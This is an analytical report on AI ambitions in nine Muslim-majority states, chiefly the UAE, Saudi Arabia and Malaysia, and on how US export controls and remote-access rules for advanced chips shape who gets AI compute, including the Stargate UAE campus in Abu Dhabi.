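# Muslim-majority states as emerging AI powers and their effect on global AI governance

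## The states, their companies and what AI power consists of

Since the late 2010s, several Muslim-majority states have made artificial intelligence a national project. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, and others followed with strategies, state companies and laws. Their governments buy the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, offer land and electricity for very large data centres, fund language models in Arabic or Kazakh, and write rules for the technology. Nine states are active enough to compare: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Indonesia, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Egypt. Their plans matter for global AI governance (the laws, standards and agreements that limit how people build and use AI) because the most capable and potentially most dangerous systems need enormous computing power, and several of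 these states are offering to host it. It is unclear whether hosting it gives them any influence over those limits.

The nine states have Muslim majorities but are not an alliance. All belong to the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot legislate for its members. The members also quarrel. From 2017 to 2021, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to it. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that bases its law on Islam, while Türkiye and Kazakhstan are republics with secular constitutions. Income per head in Qatar is dozens of times that in Pakistan. Their foreign ties also differ. Türkiye is in NATO, Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, and the UAE, Egypt and Indonesia have joined China and Russia in the BRICS group.

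None of these states designs the leading chips or trains the strongest models, so all of them depend on foreign suppliers, though some have things the suppliers want. The Middle East Institute (2026), a research institute in Washington, notes that all six Gulf monarchies have published national AI strategies, and argues that selling both energy and computing could bring them new leverage. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, is similarly optimistic about the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, though he first completed his paper in late February, before drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in early March.

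### Five parts of AI power

"AI power" includes compute, capital, models, skilled people and influence over the rules that govern AI. A state can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Compute means the chips and electricity that AI models train and run on. One measure of it is electrical power, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. For data centres, the useful figure is IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads usually add 20 to 40 per cent. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

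The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one unit as the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. A site's compute in H100-equivalents is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, divided by the H100's peak speed.

Megawatts and H100-equivalents do not convert at a fixed rate, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* follows a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, from cleared land to full operation. At the end of 2024 the data centre had 50 MW of IT power and about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 680 per megawatt. By October 2026 it had an estimated 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents, or over 1,200 per megawatt. How much computing a government gets from an announced gigawatt (1,000 MW) of electricity therefore depends on the chips, and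 access to the best chips depends on American export licences.

Such figures are rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. More than half of the Johor figure is also inferred from construction progress. The last four buildings looked mostly complete in April 2026, and Epoch AI allowed six months for finishing and start-up. Even so, the site is large, with around 40 per cent as much compute as the biggest in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's count.

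Rankings of countries by AI computing capacity can be badly wrong. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the data-centre vendor TRG Datacenters, ranks the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the UAE figure cannot be operating capacity and almost certainly includes unbuilt sites.

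A data centre also involves the state that hosts it, the company that owns the chips and the company that uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of these machines over the internet, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42, an Emirati company, as the likely owner of the chips in the first part of the large Abu Dhabi campus, and the American company OpenAI as their user. In Johor the owner of the chips is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

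Of the components of AI power, the Gulf states are strongest in capital. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and the rest to land, buildings and utilities. Few investors can spend that much. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, can, within limits. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the fund's AI company, Humain, plans over 6 gigawatts by 2034. At Epoch AI's estimate, that would cost about $230 billion, a quarter of the fund's assets. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public as the fund pushes its companies to rely less on state money.

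Models are the trained systems. Many governments want a national model, one built with state backing for the country's own language, institutions or norms, but a model called "national" can depend on a long chain of work done in other countries. *Sovereign computing infrastructure*, by Kazakhstan's state technology company, National Information Technologies, lists a Kazakh-language model called Sherkala among the country's national language models. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, lists Sherkala among "UAE-developed" models. Sherkala is built on Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta trained and released for anyone to download.

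Skilled people are harder to obtain than chips, and governments are trying several ways to get them. The UAE founded a university for this purpose. Kazakhstan runs a training programme, AI-Sana, that ranges from school olympiads to adult retraining. Humain plans a venture fund that will back only companies that use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or establish a workforce in the kingdom.

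A say over rules is the least tangible of the five. A state has it when other governments or AI companies change their conduct to meet its wishes, whether because of a law binding companies on its territory, a seat in a negotiation or a condition in a contract. The Middle East Institute's leverage argument depends on compute giving states this kind of influence. There is some evidence of pressure in the other direction. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a Washington advisory firm, told Hancock that G42 and Humain are seeking outside capital, possibly with American majority owners, to keep their access to American technology. If he is right, the chip buyers are changing their own ownership to suit the United States, which licenses the chips.

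### The main organisations

Most AI activity in the UAE runs through Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42, a technology group backed by the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, the country's "national AI champion". Among G42's companies, Khazna builds and runs data centres, Core42 sells cloud computing, and Presight sells data analysis, much of it to governments. G42 may not remain fully Emirati, since according to Hancock its executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

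MGX is an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's first fund closed at $49 billion and that the firm has invested in three competing American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models.

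Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and models and to invest in AI companies. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency created in 2019, sets policy on data and AI. It began the Arabic model ALLaM, which Humain has since taken over.

In Malaysia, by contrast, private operators such as DayOne, the Singapore company behind the Johor site, build the country's big data centres. The National AI Office, which opened in December 2024 under the Digital Ministry, coordinates policy and does not own these centres.

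### Nine states compared

A dash in the table means the comparison lacks that information, though the state may well have such a computer, model or partner. The strategies, policies and guidelines in the fourth column do not bind companies by themselves.

| State | Current compute | Main national model | Main AI law or policy | Main foreign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | First 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus built but not yet running (December 2026) | K2 Think V2 (2026) | National AI strategy | OpenAI |
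| Saudi Arabia | 467 MW of data centres of all kinds (first quarter of 2026) | ALLaM, used in Humain Chat (2025) | National AI strategy | Nvidia, Amazon, xAI |
| Qatar | — | Fanar (2024) | National AI strategy | Brookfield (Canada) |
| Malaysia | About 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 MW at one site (October 2026) | ILMU (2025), from the private group YTL | Voluntary guidelines (2024) | American and Chinese firms |
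| Indonesia | — | Sahabat-AI (2024), from the private firms Indosat and GoTo | National AI strategy (2020) | American and Chinese firms |
| Türkiye | — | — | National AI strategy (2021) | Google |
| Kazakhstan | Two state supercomputers, roughly 900 H100-equivalents (2026) | AlemLLM (2025) | Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | Presight (UAE) |
| Pakistan | — | — | National AI policy (2025) | — |
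| Egypt | — | — | National AI strategy, second edition (2025) | — |

The Saudi (467 MW) and Malaysian (473 MW) figures in the compute column are not directly comparable. The Saudi figure covers every data centre in the kingdom, including those that store bank records or serve web pages, while the Malaysian one covers a single site full of AI chips. Malaysia is also still building, and accounted for more than half of the capacity under construction in a group of five countries that includes Indonesia and Thailand, according to an AFP survey in the Malay Mail (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reports that OpenAI is among the companies taking space there.

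The UAE has more data-centre capacity than the table's first row suggests. Khazna alone ran over 360 MW of data centres in October 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the country has around 50 watts of capacity per inhabitant, level with the United States and four times the Saudi figure. Most of this capacity is for ordinary computing. The first two buildings of the big AI campus are complete but only now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

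Kazakhstan has gone further than most in building institutions. It has a ministry of AI, one of the few general AI laws anywhere, and a national model, AlemLLM, with 247 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its hardware is modest. National Information Technologies' *National Supercomputer* lists 496 Nvidia H200 chips for the larger of its two machines, Alem.Cloud. Each counts as one H100-equivalent because the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. The second machine uses the same chips and scores about seven-eighths as high on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which suggests it has about 430 of them. The single site in Johor has roughly 600 times as many H100-equivalents as the two machines combined. Kazakhstan has also looked abroad for expertise. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) mentions a joint project with Presight and traces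 AlemLLM to a platform connected with a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, the Taiwanese-born founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

Türkiye has a customs union with the European Union, which gives Turkish exporters a reason to watch European AI rules. Türkiye's first national AI strategy ran from 2021 to 2025. In November 2025, Google and the mobile operator Turkcell announced a group of Google cloud data centres in the country.

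Pakistan, with about 250 million people, has the second-largest population of the nine. In May 2025 its government set aside 2,000 MW of surplus electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, though this does not guarantee a supply of chips. Two months later the cabinet approved a national AI policy.

Egypt is the most populous Arab state. Many of the undersea cables that carry data between Europe and Asia cross its territory, so it is well placed to host data centres serving both continents, if it can pay for them. Its second AI strategy, released in January 2025, runs to 2030.

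### The distance to the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. No model from the nine states is in either group. Poleg charts Epoch AI's database of notable models by country, using figures up to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models. His chart covers only a selection of models, but the omissions would have to be very large to change this finding.

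The UAE comes closest to the frontier. In January 2026 MBZUAI, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model designed for step-by-step reasoning. The developers themselves describe its base model as "fully frontier-class" (MBZUAI, 2026). Abu Dhabi's firmest connection to the frontier is financial. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, MGX's stake in the company showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion.

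## How US export rules decide who receives advanced AI chips

The United States can decide who buys advanced chips because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but US law also covers foreign-made chips if their makers relied on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It decides which chips need an export licence, for which recipients and on what conditions. The rules apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An Emirati company that has bought chips legally may therefore still need American permission to transfer them to another company in the UAE.

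### What the rules cover

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,832.

The main category of controlled chips, which BIS labels 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes some slower chips with high computing performance for their area. Category 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, so an importer cannot avoid the rules by buying whole servers. Weaker chips fall under 3A090.b and need a licence for fewer destinations.

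### Where the chips go, who uses them and who owns the user

BIS can require a licence based on any one of three facts about a shipment: which country the chips are going to, who the end user is, and where the end user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

US export rules treat a country largely according to its Country Groups, which are lettered and numbered lists. A country can be in several groups at once. Group A:5 contains about three dozen close partners, including most of NATO, and A:6 is a shorter list of other partners. The D groups contain countries that concern the United States: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

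The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. A year later, it widened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the chips to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. The requirement covered the Gulf states because they were in D:4, the missile-technology list, which long predates concern about AI.

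The nine states stood as follows in December 2026.

| State | Country Group that matters for chips | Does an ordinary local company need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5, since July 2026 | Yes, under a requirement that names the UAE |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Pakistan | D:4 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | D:1 | Yes |
| Malaysia, Indonesia | None of those above | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Türkiye | A:5 | No |

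A company can also need a licence because of what it has done. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of firms it considers a risk. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted seven companies, including Singapore's Megaspeed and two Malaysian firms, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The listing bars them from buying advanced chips but does not automatically extend to companies they own. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover those companies, then suspended it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

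Since November 2023, a company has also needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Kuala Lumpur company with a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese for this purpose.

### From country quotas to individual deals

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted the world into three tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, in the top tier, and Macau and the D:5 countries in the bottom one. Every other country was in the middle tier, including all nine states compared here, even Türkiye, which is in NATO and Group A:5.

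Each middle-tier country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Johor data centre alone now has almost twelve times that much compute. American cloud companies could have applied for a status that let them build outside the quotas, so the rule might still have allowed a site of that size, but it would have given Washington a say over who built it.

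The quotas never took effect. Exporters had 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025 (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

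As a result, chip exports to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Pakistan and Kazakhstan still needed licences under the 2023 rules, while exports to Malaysia and Indonesia did not, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent. So the Johor site grew to its present size while BIS enforced no licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination. The Gulf states had to negotiate for their chips, even though they are much closer military partners of the United States than Malaysia is.

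In November 2025 the Commerce Department individually authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each approved chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each company could buy nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent of the Johor site's total. Like ordinary export licences, these named the recipient and set a ceiling, so a company that wanted more chips had to apply again.

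In January 2026, BIS also loosened its policy towards China itself. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and began to judge applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets further conditions. It does not cover Blackwell chips, which are well over the TPP limit.

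The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors there. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along and that exporters still needed licences.

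The guidance was less strict for data centres that already had such chips. "Bona fide operators" did not have to stop using them until BIS gave further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS did not define the phrase or give a timetable.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

The UAE obtained a more favourable export status, which is better than a series of licences. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 removed the country from Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). Hawkins (2026) stresses how much the Emirati government can now receive without a licence, from AI chips to oil and gas technology (*Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

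The UAE's move to A:5 did not remove the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS wrote the UAE into that requirement by name. Exports of these chips to other A:5 countries normally need no licence, as the Turkish case shows. Sending advanced chips to the UAE, or transferring them within it, still requires a licence unless the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) and every end user are approved entities. The same test applies to the weaker chips in 3A090.b. A new Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations lists the approved entities in three classes.

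All agencies of the UAE government qualify, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. They can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items. State-owned corporations and the government's contractors and grantees do not qualify.

Two Emirati companies, G42 (including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42, may receive advanced chips without a licence but do not get the wider exception. Khazna and Presight, which also belong to G42, are not on the list.

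**Eight American companies and their subsidiaries** get both the chips and the wider exception: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them. BIS made the exception because data centres also need other export-controlled items, such as thermal cameras.

Other companies can apply to become approved entities. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, is not an approved entity, but BIS announced that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the firm.

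BIS explained in the preamble that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text, a note to the table that lists the two companies, has no ownership condition. It provides that their authorisation "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027", unless BIS gives notice otherwise. As the note is worded, G42 could become a US company in time and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing. BIS could also extend the approval if G42 had not become a US company.

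The rule also does not define "U.S. company", which leaves BIS to decide whether the term means a company with American headquarters, which is how the rule describes the eight, or one with mostly American shareholders. The difference matters to G42, because selling a majority stake to American companies would not by itself move its headquarters from Abu Dhabi.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

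Until November 2026, the export rules governed who could receive a chip but not who could rent time on it. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could still use them remotely in Malaysia, as long as someone else owned them.

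A rule effective on 19 November 2026 narrowed the gap. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.)

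The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) centres on a new licence requirement. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement depends on the customer's home country and applies to data centres "wherever located", but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

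"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100-equivalents, or 0.13 per cent of the Johor site. A customer just below the limit, running about 758 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would get about 1.9 × 10^25 eight-bit operations. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It is enough to train a useful model but far too little for a frontier model in 2026.

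Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between buildings if these are "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a single system. BIS also covered changes of use, so an operator that imports chips for local banks and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This is much stricter than the May guidance, which had left existing operators alone. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in shops and social media feeds. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which uses Malaysian chips.

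The rule restricts the chips based on what the exporter or operator knows about their use, and does not treat renting as an export. This makes it compatible, at least formally, with BIS's earlier advice. Enforcement therefore depends on how well data centre operators know their customers, whose direct and indirect ownership BIS requires them to check.

The rule also added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licence list, regardless of what their customers do. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that exporters file reports. BIS also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the Country Groups. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls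 on the trained parameters of AI models.

American ownership is now the easiest way to get chips in the UAE, Malaysia and Indonesia, the main host states outside Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The eight companies in Supplement No. 8 qualify in the UAE because they are American, and G42 has been told to become American. In Malaysia and Indonesia, having an American parent removes the country-based licence requirement. This favours the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. A host state can still have many chips on its territory, but fewer will belong to its own companies.

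### One server rack, five recipients

Under US export rules, one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.9 million, equivalent to some 180 H100 chips.

*A UAE ministry* can receive the rack without a licence. If the ministry has a state-owned company receive and use the rack instead, the exemption no longer applies, because the rule excludes state-owned companies. For everyone on the list, approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override the end-use restrictions in part 744 of the regulations, which include the new data-centre requirement. Even a ministry could therefore need a licence for its chips if it meant to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

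G42 can receive racks of advanced AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, if all the end users are also approved. OpenAI, the expected user of the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, is approved. After that date, G42 needs a licence for each further purchase unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security has extended G42's approval. If the approval ended, G42 could keep the chips it had already received, since the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers. The campus could also keep growing, because OpenAI or Microsoft could import racks in their own names.

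An Emirati company that is not on the list needs a licence from the start. It can apply for one or apply to be added to the list. If it has a Chinese parent company, it also falls under the 2023 requirement for such companies.

Humain needs a licence because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4 and has no counterpart to Supplement No. 8. It may already have one. The November 2025 approval of 35,000 chips would cover about 486 such racks. Humain could receive eligible racks within that total on the agreed conditions, but would need a new licence for any beyond it.

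On 18 November 2026, a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could have imported the rack without a licence and rented all of it to a company in Beijing. A day later, it needed a licence simply because it was in Malaysia. Having a Chinese customer triggers a separate requirement, but only above a threshold. Four racks, at about 11.5 million TPP, fall just under it, and a fifth raises the total above it, to 14.4 million. An American cloud company in the same building would be exempt from the requirement based on location but not from the one based on the Chinese customer.

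### The dispute over loosening

The Trump administration broadly argues that Gulf states have the money and electricity to build large data centres whatever Washington does. If they cannot buy American chips, the argument goes, they will buy Chinese ones, and their engineers, software and later purchases will follow. The administration would rather they depend on American technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made similar arguments for selling more chips to the Gulf in 2025, as did Nvidia. BIS still says it is committed to the global adoption of American technology, even in its announcement of the November restrictions. American companies and allied governments had also protested against the Diffusion Rule, which put friendly countries under quotas.

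The claim that buyers would turn to China is the weak step in the argument. Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad on a scale that worried the Treasury and the National Security Council, so China probably does not have many good chips of its own to spare for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Chinese supply could improve, and a government that only wants to run finished models needs less than one that wants to train them. But for the very large sites in the Gulf, the threat to buy Chinese chips was not very credible in 2026.

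The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the UAE rule by citing the country's help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's improved export controls. Only the last has much to do with whether chips will be diverted. BIS acknowledged in the same document that illicit procurement networks might exploit the UAE's new status and its position as a shipping hub. It keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for this.

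Critics worry mainly that the chips will be diverted to China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Republican hawks are also concerned, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. He welcomed the November rule for closing a loophole that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Critics can point to Megaspeed, the Singapore company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

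Sacks answered that the racks are huge and that an inspector can count them. That reasonably addresses smuggling from a few well-known sites, but not renting, because a Chinese company can use a rack from thousands of kilometres away without moving it. The November rule is meant to address renting, and it will work only if operators find out who is really behind their customers' accounts.

The other objection is that loosening export rules gives away bargaining power. A government that must apply for every large shipment has an incentive to keep meeting American conditions. The Diffusion Rule's quotas relied on this incentive, since a country could get more chips by accepting American security terms. The UAE rule gives up some bargaining power, but less than its title suggests. BIS can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027 or amend the list at any time, and the UAE will want each new generation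 of chips. The objection is strongest for the government agencies, because their approval has no end date and includes the armed forces, whose computing outsiders will find the hardest to inspect.

Congress may tighten the rules further. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would write control of remote access into the export statute itself, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through chip sales. The law firm Latham & Watkins was already advising exporters on the bill in March, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In early December 2026, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that they were seeking Trump's approval before going ahead.

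## The United Arab Emirates: hosting American computing power

The UAE has better terms for buying advanced chips than any other Gulf state, and it gave a lot to get them. The bargain dates from May 2025, when the UAE and the United States signed a framework for cooperation on AI during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The UAE provides land, electricity and money for very large data centres, promises to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, and invests in data centres in the United States. In return, the United States allows the chips to be exported to the UAE. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

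The size of the UAE's promised investment in the United States is the vaguest part of the deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions a renewed Emirati commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but does not define "matching". If it means a dollar in the United States for every dollar at home, the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would oblige the UAE to spend roughly $190 billion in America, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* puts a broader Emirati pledge at $1.4 trillion. That is about two and a half times the UAE's annual GDP, so the pledge is best read as an ambition, although the country's trade minister said in July 2026 that the investments were ahead of schedule.

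Some critics suspect that private money helped too. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee reported that Emirati officials and companies put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser, its president's brother and the chairman of G42, backed the investment. The staff counted at least ten later administration decisions that benefited the UAE, including access to chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected the implication at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He argued that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

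The timing alone does not prove a trade. Saudi Arabia's Humain got approval for 35,000 chips in the same month as G42, which fits Helberg's account. But Saudi Arabia has not received a rule comparable to the UAE's of July 2026. The UAE's help in the war against Iran could explain that difference, and so could the investment.

### The campus and who does what in it

The 2025 plan was for a single campus of 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce stressed that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, close enough for an AI service in Abu Dhabi to respond quickly. Running day and night at five gigawatts, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's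 current demand.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. It is named after Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI runs with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42's Khazna is building it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake became minority shareholders in Khazna in April 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. In May 2025 the partners announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate Stargate UAE. G42 will probably own the first chips and OpenAI will use them, so the building and hardware may be largely Emirati property while the computing serves an American company.

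It is less clear how much of the campus the UAE may use itself. The Commerce Department announced that the compute was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies, but gave no percentage for the UAE. Reported chip allowances suggest that G42 would get at most a fifth of the chips. TNW gives a ceiling of 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year for the whole partnership, while Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 a year. G42's share would be smaller if Oracle's purchases count towards the same 100,000.

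Emiratis will also use the machines as OpenAI's customers. OpenAI promised to make the UAE the first country with ChatGPT enabled nationwide, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Access to these services could be valuable to the UAE, but OpenAI and the US government can change the terms, and it gives the country no obvious right to decide what else OpenAI runs on the cluster.

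### Was the first part running by December 2026?

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that Khazna had finished the two buildings that will hold the site's first 200 megawatts. But the site was only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper.

This is a modest delay. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). Construction took about 18 months from the first land clearing in June 2025, through a war in which Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE. Khazna's other big AI building, a 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman, ran more than a year late.

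The date of 1 December 2026 that Epoch AI's timeline gives for the two Abu Dhabi buildings becoming operational is a projection. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from 16 November 2025, when both buildings were partly constructed and no others had clearly been started. To its analysts, the pair looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster, so they expected all three to be ready at about the same time. Their construction forecast was close, and Epoch AI's page, updated in mid-November 2026, still listed zero compute in operation.

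| Epoch AI's projection | First 200 MW | Full Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
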